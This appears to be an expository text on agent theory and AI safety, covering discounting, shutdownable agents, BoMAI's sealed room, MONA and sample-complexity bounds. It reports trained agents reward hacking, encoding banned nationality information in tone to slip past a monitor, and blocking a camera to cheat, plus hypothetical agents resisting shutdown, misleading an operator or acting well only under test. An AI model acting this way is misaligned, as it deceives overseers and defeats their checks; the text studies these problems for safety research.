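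The longest delay an agent will accept grows only with the logarithm of the gain. At a discount factor of 0.5 per year, a plan worth a million times the alternative can take up to about 20 years and still be preferred. Steep discounting therefore rules out very slow plans but not quick ones. If an agent could take control of its own reward within a year, discounting would reduce the value of that gain by at most half.

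A designer can also reduce the possible gain from waiting by building an agent that does well at its ordinary task. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent already earns 0.5 on every step, no plan can more than double its reward, so with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 it will wait at most one year. An agent that earns 0.001 per step could increase its reward a thousandfold, so it would wait much longer.

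The yearly factor can hide how patient the agent is from one step to the next. At one step per second, a yearly factor of 0.5 corresponds to γ ≈ 0.999999978. With γ = 0.999, the agent would wait less than two hours for the thousandfold gain, but it would also have practically no interest in a useful project that pays off after a week.

### An episode boundary

With a hard boundary, every reward in the current episode has weight 1 and every later reward has weight 0. No reward after the boundary, however large, can make up for a loss before it. Within an episode, the agent keeps to its plans, as an agent with a fixed lifetime would. When the next episode starts, that episode's rewards get weight 1, but the agent has no reason to prepare for them during the current episode.

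Within an episode, however, the agent is perfectly patient. If it can gain influence over the world and benefit from it before the episode ends, the episode boundary gives no protection. How much the boundary helps therefore depends on what the agent can achieve in that time.

### Preferences only between lifetimes of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives of the agent up to shutdown) of the same length. With some further conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths.

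Suppose an agent will be shut down either early or late. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, early shutdown has probability 0.9, and the agent's utility is 5 if shutdown comes early and 12 if it comes late. If it spends resources on blocking the button, early shutdown has probability 0.1, and the utilities fall to 4 and 11. An agent that maximizes expected utility compares 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 5.7 with 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.3 and blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time, 5 with 4 for early and 12 with 11 for late. It leaves the button alone because blocking is worse in both cases.

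Such an agent can still make long plans, and if it lives for ten years, it may care a great deal about the tenth. The proposal removes a motive for resisting shutdown, but not the motive to acquire resources that would improve the agent's results in a lifetime of a given length. Thornley and four colleagues tested an earlier version in 2024 on simple agents in grid worlds. They reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing the same length of life, and the agents learned to vary the length while still pursuing their goal effectively. These agents were far too simple to show whether the training would work on capable systems.

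### BoMAI and its sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines an episode boundary with a physical barrier. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent's actions are short texts on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

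If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then all the rewards it cares about are fixed. It may want to influence the operator, but it gains nothing from power outside the room. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious. The operator is there to judge tasks that no program can score, not as a safety measure.

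At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model, a program that predicts observations and rewards from BoMAI's actions. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward for the episode under that model. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions instead. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from the episode, capped at 1, much as in Inq and Mentee.

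### Why the room is not enough

BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. In one possible world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters. Another might treat the reward as the number in the computer's memory at some later time, after the door has opened. An agent that planned with the second model could see a benefit in getting somebody outside to alter the memory. As long as nobody has ever altered it, both models make the same predictions, so the agent cannot tell from its observations which one is correct.

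Cohen and colleagues therefore build a preference between such models into the prior. Each world-model is a program with two working memories, one limited in size and one unlimited. It can use only the limited memory during an episode, but it can use both between episodes. The limited memory is enough to simulate the room, and the program can simulate changes in the outside world after the episode ends. A model in which the reward depends on later events outside must simulate those events before it outputs the reward, so it should need more of the limited memory.

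The prior multiplies a model's weight by a constant β, between 0 and 1, for each extra cell of this memory. With β = 0.01, if two models are alike except that one needs ten more cells, that model starts with 10⁻²⁰ of the other's weight. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), which presents the later version of the theory, also counts the program's internal states as memory, since a program could otherwise store information there without reducing the model's weight.

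### The theorems on performance

These theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight. This is the grain of truth condition, which Cohen and colleagues call the Prior Support Assumption. The priors must also have finite entropy, as they must for Inq and Mentee.

The exploration theorem bounds the sum, over all episodes, of the squared probability that the mentor takes over. The expected value of this sum is at most

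η × (entropy of the prior) / (prior weight of the environment × prior weight of the mentor's policy)

where η is the constant that sets how eagerly BoMAI explores. If η is 1, the entropy is 10 and both prior weights are 0.01, the bound is 100,000. The expected number of episodes with an exploration probability of 10 per cent or more is then at most 10 million. The total number of mentor-led episodes may still grow without limit. If the probability in episode i were 1/i, for example, the squares would have a finite sum, but the mentor would keep returning at ever longer intervals, about 14 times in the first million episodes.

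Two further theorems show that, with probability 1, BoMAI's chosen model becomes accurate about what happens in an episode, both when the mentor acts and when BoMAI acts on its own plans. The performance theorem follows much as it does for Mentee, because BoMAI picks the plan with the highest estimated value under its model, and in the limit the model's estimates are accurate for both that plan and the mentor's policy.

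For any ε > 0, BoMAI's expected reward falls more than ε below the mentor's in only finitely many episodes. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence and expect the agent to do far better than its mentor, but they don't prove that it will. Like Mentee's guarantee, the theorem does not count losses from earlier irreversible mistakes.

### How harmful world-models lose out

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards correspond to something in the real world that actions in the current episode cannot influence through events outside the room. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in changing the outside world.

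The unambitiousness theorem states that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. For example, a designer can choose β small enough that, with at least 99 per cent probability, every model chosen after some episode is benign. The theorem does not give the number of that episode.

The proof needs the Space Requirements Assumption, which states that every harmful model that is accurate enough about the agent's actual behaviour uses more memory than the true model. It then combines three facts:

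1. The chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires.
2. From then on, a harmful model could be chosen only if it used more memory than the true one.
3. With a small enough β, models that use more memory than the true one very probably stop being chosen.

In the last step, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that need more memory than the true one into a single rival hypothesis. In the true environment, the probability that the evidence ever favours this rival by a factor of 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the prior favours the true model by more than 1,000 to 1, the rival therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever becoming more probable than the true model. The designer can make these prior odds as large as they want by lowering β.

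A small β may require more of the mentor's time. If the true model needs 100 memory cells, its weight contains the factor β¹⁰⁰, which is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for β = 0.5 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for β = 0.1. The bound on exploration is inversely proportional to this weight. BoMAI might explore much less than the bound allows, but no theorem guarantees that it learns quickly under a strong memory penalty.

### Doubts about the assumptions

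Little evidence supports the Space Requirements Assumption. For ten standard control tasks on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues compared the number of variables in the task's state with the width of the smallest neural network that performed above the median. For two variables the network had 20 units in its widest layer, for eight it had 64 or 128, and for 24 it had 400 or 1,600. The trend fits the idea that larger environments need more memory. But these networks mostly chose actions rather than simulating the world, and nobody had tried to make them as small as possible. The assumption concerns an environment that contains another one, and the researchers acknowledge finding no data on that case.

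The assumption could fail if a harmful model can reuse the memory it needs to model the room. The room contains a person who knows a lot about the outside world, so an accurate model of the room already includes some of that knowledge. It is an open question whether the rest of that knowledge would always need extra memory.

BoMAI is impossible to run because the Prior Support Assumption requires it to consider a simulation of the entire world, alongside countless others. A practical version would use approximations, and the proof doesn't show that an approximation would remain unambitious. The argument also depends on a room that lets no information out and a computer that nobody has tampered with. Cohen and colleagues offer a design for the room that they think a country or a large company could afford.

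Even if every assumption holds, an unambitious agent may give bad answers. It is rewarded for answers the operator likes, and these may be wrong. In the online discussion of Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagines an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to answer no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital ends the episode and its rewards. Cohen and colleagues respond to the general worry about bad answers by arguing that designers can safely correct such faults by trial and error once the agent has no ambitions outside the room. They also suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early.

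### Why the result is asymptotic

The proof needs the limit mainly to ensure that BoMAI's model is accurate. Early on, BoMAI may choose a model that is both harmful and inaccurate, and the Space Requirements Assumption does not cover such models. Lowering β does not rule them out, because an inaccurate model can be very small.

In his post, Cohen says he suspects the agent is unambitious for its whole lifetime, but the title includes "asymptotically" because he has proved this only in the limit. The published papers give an informal argument for the stronger claim. BoMAI should learn quickly that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and mentor-led episodes could teach it this directly. BoMAI itself never observes the outside world, so it should take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans there. This order of events is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues describe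 the argument as hand-waving.

In the discussion of Cohen's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned how much the limit contributes. He pointed out that a bad model loses weight whenever the agent acts on it and it predicts the consequences wrongly. Such a model can mislead the agent only finitely often, so a theorem about eventual safety might hold without any special prior, but it would allow the agent to learn from dangerous attempts. Cohen answered that his proof shows the agent's beliefs about harmful actions becoming accurate without the agent ever trying them. They were discussing an earlier version with a different prior, but the answer also applies to the published proof, where the memory penalty corrects beliefs that observation cannot.

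### Myopic training and myopic behaviour

BoMAI is myopic by construction, because its program searches for the plan with the most reward in the current episode. Most modern systems are trained neural networks, and nobody writes their aims into the program. Training on short episodes rewards a network for doing well in each episode. A network that has a long-term aim but always behaves well during training earns the same reward as one that cares only about the episode, so an observer cannot tell them apart by reward alone.

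In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) state that short-sighted training removes an incentive for multi-step misbehaviour but does not guarantee that the system never engages in it. They give a harmless example of how training and behaviour can differ in this way. Language models learn to predict one word-piece at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. The researchers also cite Richard Ngo's concern that a system might learn to do its own optimisation over longer periods.

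A myopic objective can also produce far-sighted behaviour by design. The earlier example offered a choice between a single reward of 10 for shutting down and a reward of 1 on every later step. An agent that counts only the next reward shuts down. If an overseer adds an approval score equal to the discounted value of what follows, with γ = 0.99, continuing scores 99 immediately, so the same agent continues. If the approval score always equals the discounted optimal value of the future, a fully myopic agent makes the same choices as a patient one.

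### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately use far-sighted approval in Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that trains an agent to maximise the reward of its current step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what happened afterwards. The agent should then learn only long-term plans whose steps already look sensible to the overseer.

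MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as weakening a test and then exploiting it. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the earlier step, which encourages both. Under MONA, the later reward has no effect on the earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action.

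They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Over ten training runs per method, the ordinary agent learned to write correct but very easy tests. It collected more reward than MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

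In the second, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the task so that the right decision matched nationality in every case, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow in only 70 per cent. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide the information in its tone, describing identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Its average monitoring penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while MONA's barely changed. MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

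The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when a box goes in within view of a camera, so the intended behaviour earns a little less than 1. An agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and earn nearly 2. Agents with a long enough optimisation horizon learned to block the camera, but the fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers added errors to the approval score, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without hacking.

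Approval based on outcomes can undo the protection. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model complete the task and used the result as the approval score. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. The researchers expect safety to fall as approval depends more on real outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

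MONA does not prevent misbehaviour within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers. An agent trained with it also misses good plans that no overseer would recognise as good in advance. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. They do not recommend MONA for present systems, because the risks it addresses are still limited and it could reduce performance.

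### A later test with learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the original team's released results for agents trained with a neural network. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. These figures come from the original data, so they confirm what the team reported but are not an independent replication.

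The approval score in those runs came from an exact calculation, which no real overseer could provide. Heath replaced it with two trained classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and used the difference as the score. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did what was intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases and mostly failed at the task.

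The absence of cheating is weak evidence because an agent that rarely completes a task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes its poor performance to too little training. A full-length run would show whether learned approval can support good performance and whether the cheating then returns.

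### Long-term planning agents as a legal category

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose laws that regulate agents according to their planning horizon. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have reason to secure its reward against human interference. Testing could not settle whether it was safe, because the agent could behave well during any test it recognised, and a test realistic enough to fool it might itself be dangerous. They conclude that governments should not allow developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability, and should control the resources needed to build them.

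BoMAI would probably fall outside this category if its episodes were short. Other systems are less clear. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 could still follow a ten-year plan if the gain were large enough, so a regulator would have to consider the size of possible gains as well as the discount factor. Because a system's behaviour can differ from its objective, one trained only on short tasks might also acquire long-term aims that the definition misses. However, an inspector can check the length of training episodes and the source of the rewards much more easily than find out what a trained network is aiming at.

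If Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence is right, a long horizon alone is weak grounds for the proposed ban. His criticism weakens the argument about testing less, because that argument requires only a serious possibility that such an agent would be dangerous.

Christiano worried that anyone who relied on BoMAI for merely convincing answers would soon fall behind competitors with less restricted advisers. He was not writing about regulation, but a developer or country that gave up long-term planners while others kept them would face the same pressure. MONA similarly gives up some performance for safety, and a rule that applied to all developers would at least keep the more cautious ones from being the only ones to do so.

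## What a result about the limit says about finite time

The theorem about BoMAI does not specify an episode from which the agent is unambitious. Theorems about asymptotic optimality similarly do not specify when an agent becomes close to optimal, and an agent can delay its start by any finite time and still be asymptotically optimal.

Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments under geometric discounting. Suppose a programmer makes it press one useless button for a trillion steps, which takes about 31,700 years at one step per second, then erases its memory and lets it run normally. The environment it faces after the restart is still computable, because a program can contain the finite history so far. The optimality result therefore applies from the restart, and the delayed agent is strongly asymptotically optimal too, even if it fell into a trap during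 the delay and the damage is permanent. In an environment without traps, it can still reach everything it could reach at the start, but it has lost a trillion steps of reward.

Mathematicians call this a tail property because it depends only on what happens after any given step, however late. Nobody can confirm or refute such a property by watching an agent for a finite time.

### Convergence, rates and totals

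Stronger guarantees limit how fast the gap shrinks or how large the losses can be in total.

| Guarantee about the gap dₜ | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| dₜ → 0 | The gap stays below 0.01 from some step on | Which step |
| dₜ ≤ 1/√t | The gap is at most 0.01 from step 10,000 on | Whether the total loss is finite |
| d₁ + d₂ + … ≤ 100 | The gap exceeds 0.01 on fewer than 10,000 steps | When those steps occur |

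A known rate does not imply a bounded total. Under the rate in the table, the sum of the gaps can reach about 2,000 after a million steps and keep growing. A bounded total does not imply a rate either, since it allows a gap of 1 at step one trillion.

No finite bound on mistakes can hold for all computable environments. Suppose an agent guesses bits one at a time, earns 1 for each correct guess, and sees the right bit after each guess. For any such agent, there is an environment in which each of the first million bits is the one the agent is less likely to guess, and every later bit is 0. A program can list the first million bits, so this environment is computable even if the agent is not. The agent makes at least 500,000 mistakes on average, and the same construction works for any number of bits. A finite bound must therefore depend on the environment or apply to a smaller class of environments.

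### Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors

For prediction, the bound can depend on the complexity of the truth. Ray Solomonoff published such a result in 1978. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities, and let the predictor be a mixture that gives them weight 2 to the power −K. The argument for binary sequences is short:

1. The mixture gives every sequence at least 2 to the power −K times its true probability.
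2. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore at most K bits, however long the sequence.
3. Each error in the predicted probability of the next bit adds, on average, at least twice its square to this logarithm, in natural units.

The expected sum of squared errors over all time is therefore at most (K ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K. If K is 1,000, the expected sum is at most 347, so the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 is less than 35,000. The sequence of a million hostile bits is consistent with this bound, because its shortest program may be about a million bits long.

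This is a bound on the total, so it doesn't give a time after which predictions are good. No program can compute K in general, so a user usually cannot work out the bound in advance. The bound also covers only prediction, and Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee.

### Counting an agent's bad steps

For agents that act, theorists often use sample complexity. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it, following Sham Kakade's 2003 definition, as an upper bound, holding with probability at least 1 − δ, on the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in MDPs) if this bound grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, the largest reward, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and 1/(1 − γ).

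Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved upper and lower bounds for finite MDPs that match up to logarithmic factors, although their main upper bound assumes that each action has at most two possible next states. The problem is easier when the learner can use a simulator to see the result of any action in any state. For that case, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an almost tight bound that grows as SA/(1 − γ)³, for S states and A actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, this expression is 40,000 for γ = 0.9, 40 million for γ = 0.99 and 40 billion for γ = 0.999.

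Much of this growth comes from the units. These papers usually measure ε in unnormalised discounted reward, whose maximum grows as 1/(1 − γ), so a fixed ε is a smaller fraction of that maximum as γ rises. In a bound of order 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³), fixing the tolerance in normalised value instead cancels two of the three factors of 1/(1 − γ). Each extra nine in γ, such as going from 0.9 to 0.99, then multiplies the bound by about ten instead of a thousand.

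*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) extended this approach to environments that depend on the whole history. The agent is given N candidate environments, one of which is the true one. When two remaining candidates assign sufficiently different values to some candidate's optimal policy, the agent follows that policy for roughly one effective horizon and compares the reward it receives with both predictions. It discards a candidate once its accumulated prediction error is too large. The agent compares returns rather than single transitions because the same history never occurs twice.

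Up to logarithmic factors, the number of bad steps is at most of order N/(ε²(1 − γ)³), and Lattimore and colleagues give a matching lower bound. The constants are large. For ten environments, γ = 0.9, 95 per cent confidence and a permitted gap of 0.1 in normalised value, N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) is 10,000, but the explicit bound exceeds ten trillion steps. Lattimore and colleagues also find that a uniform bound for an infinite class generally requires compactness, which the class of all computable environments lacks.

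Like asymptotic optimality, sample complexity can hide permanent damage, since walking into a trap may add only one bad step to the count.

### What success at long goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a finite guarantee of a different kind. They start from an agent that is already competent and ask what its behaviour reveals about the environment. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its failure rate is δ if it achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. In a finite, fully observed MDP where the agent can reach every state from every other, its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

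√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.0075 at n = 10,001. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs goals about nine times as deep for the same accuracy.

In the proof, the probabilities are inferred from how the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often some action in state s leads to state s′. The agent's goal is to take that action in s 100 times, and its first move commits it to a bet that either at most k of the attempts will lead to s′ or more than k will. A competent agent bets on the more likely outcome whenever the difference in probability is large enough. If its choice switches at about k = 70, the probability that the action leads to s′ is about 0.7.

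Richens and colleagues also prove that no such estimate is possible for an optimal myopic agent, one whose goals must all be achieved on the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to reach a goal state, but the right choice is the same whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The result does not cover an agent with long episodes, which may need an accurate model of everything that can happen before the episode ends.

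They tested the method on agents trained from random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the model, at least in small environments.

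*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. For random agents, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two outcomes achieves at least half of the best possible probability without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, with an error that falls as (log n)/n.

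Kim and Lee's AIQI becomes nearly optimal without an explicit model of the world, but it is not a counterexample to the theorem. AIQI pursues a single reward, whereas the theorem concerns a policy that can pursue many different goals. A model can also be recoverable from a policy without being a separate part of the program, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses it for planning. The theorem also sets no limit on how long an agent needs to become competent.

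### Logical induction and the case for limit criteria

Some researchers have deliberately chosen a criterion about the limit. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues study how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. For those probabilities to be perfectly consistent, the program would have to work out every logical consequence of its axioms, which no program can do.

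"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities for logical statements as daily prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. On any given day, the prices may still be wrong or inconsistent, and a trader may make a finite profit.

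This condition implies that each price converges and that the limiting prices are consistent with one another. If a fast program lists an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find. But changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the definition, so a market with arbitrary prices for the first trillion days can still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues present their algorithm as a theoretical construction because it is far too slow for practical use.

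Limit criteria are useful partly because any agent with a finite guarantee must also meet them. If an agent's sample complexity is finite, its gap eventually stays below ε. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can achieve this in all computable environments for ε below 1/4, so no deterministic agent can have a finite sample complexity bound in all of them either. A limit criterion also lets researchers show that a goal is attainable before they look for a fast method.

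The objection is that real agents may never get near the limit. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step has about a 0.004 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps. Even among agents that run for a long time, the criterion can favour the worse one, as in the earlier example where Thompson sampling tried about 500 useless buttons for a tiny gain. A limit criterion is therefore better suited to rejecting designs than to ranking those that pass.

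### Learners that never settle

An agent can keep changing its behaviour forever and still be asymptotically optimal. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and after each step they swap with probability 0.01. Always pressing the same button averages 0.5 per step in the long run. Staying with a button after it gives 1 and switching after it gives 0 averages 0.99. This second rule is a fixed policy in that it specifies an action for every history, but an agent that follows it never settles on one button.

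Research on continual reinforcement learning concerns such changing environments. Kim and Lee cite 2023 work by David Abel and colleagues on problems where an agent can act optimally only if it keeps learning. They add that the theory of universal agents assumes a perfect Bayesian learner, so it doesn't cover problems like catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. A learner with limited memory may never approach the optimal value, in which case asymptotic optimality can't be used to compare it with other limited learners.

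In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Esraa Elelimy and colleagues propose judging such learners by a form of deviation regret, which is broadly how much an agent would have gained by changing its behaviour in specified ways. With the two buttons, an agent that waits for two failures before it switches earns about 0.98 per step. Switching after one failure would have earned 0.01 more, which is the agent's regret for this deviation. The measure is useful after finitely many steps, but its value depends on which deviations the designer allows.

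### Experiments with approximations

Aslanides and colleagues compared universal agents in 10-by-10 mazes where the agent could see only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls. Moving over an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. One tile gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75, so an agent that found it and stayed there earned 75 per step on average. The agents used γ = 0.99, and the researchers averaged the results of 50 runs.

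Thompson sampling did worse than a Bayes-optimal agent, although only Thompson sampling has a general guarantee of asymptotic optimality. It searched slowly because it kept choosing a possible location for the reward, walking there and waiting. Its planner also looked only six steps ahead, which covers about 6 per cent of the discount weight at γ = 0.99. If the agent sampled an environment with the reward further away, it could not plan a route there. The difference was smaller when both agents had a ten-step planner and 100 milliseconds per action. The results therefore depend on the planner as well as on how each agent explores.

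The Bayes-optimal agent did significantly better when it had to learn both the maze's layout and the reward's location than when it had to learn only the location, because greater uncertainty made it explore more. Both versions largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20-by-20 maze, the agent settled for a poor source of reward without having found a better one, much as the theory of the "good enough effect" predicts.

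Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI against an established approximation of AIXI. Both agents predicted with context tree weighting, a fast method that averages over many models of how the next bit depends on recent bits. The AIXI approximation also used tree search to plan.

| Test | Task | Steps in each return | Levels of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it | 4 | 9 |
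| Kuhn poker | Bet with a three-card deck and hidden cards | 2 | 9 |
| 4×4 grid | Find the goal tile | 12 | 13 |

Kim and Lee plot average reward from eight runs per test. In all three tests, AIQI did better for a given amount of computing time because it did no planning. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation for 10,000, and on the grid they cut the approximation's planning to 40 simulations per action to save time. They note that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation, so the tests show a difference in speed rather than in what the agents can eventually achieve.

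The results do not test the optimality theorem because the experiments made the interval between recorded returns equal to the length of the returns, and the proof requires a longer interval. With equal lengths, the theorem's conditions guarantee only that the gap is eventually at most 5, which is already true because the gap can never exceed 1.

### Do trained systems approach AIXI?

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that announced its launch in 2026, believes that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The report *From AGI to ASI* similarly describes universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Cole Wyeth belongs to AIXI Labs and co-wrote that report, so the two sources are not independent.

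AIXI Labs acknowledges that its claim needs more rigor. It is unsure how closely agents would approach AIXI and by what route, and it lists open questions about limits on computing power and about agents that reason about themselves. Wyeth provisionally makes the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. He and his colleagues argue that textbook methods leave out the central difficulty because they assume away traps.

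A commenter on the announcement accepts that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that popular training methods produce such a sequence. AIXI treats the reward as given, whereas developers use it as a signal for the behaviour they want. The commenter argues that developers rely on pretraining and short episodes because these make the signal relatively effective, and that developers will move to longer tasks only if it stays effective. The commenter would like to see a sequence of agents that get steadily better at working out what people want, until one starts to ignore the signal as AIXI would.

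Elsewhere in the discussion, a member of the lab calls large language models the best known approximation of AIXI. This is plausible for prediction, but the commenter's objection concerns what the agent does about reward.

The lab's claim is hard to assess as it stands. Leike and Hutter showed that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate almost any computable policy, so "some version of AIXI" excludes very little unless the claim also restricts the prior. Whether a sequence converges doesn't depend on any finite number of its terms, so no finite series of AI systems could refute convergence. To be testable, the claim would have to predict a difference between particular systems, for example that those trained on longer tasks tamper with their reward more often.

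METR's measurements of task length cannot settle the question, because they measure what a system can do, not how much weight its objective gives to the future. With far-sighted approval, as in MONA, a fully myopic agent could complete a task that takes a person 16 hours. An agent with γ = 0.999999 could fail at a five-minute task because it cannot program. Longer tasks on METR's chart are therefore evidence that systems have become better at carrying out long plans, but not that their objectives give more weight to the distant future.
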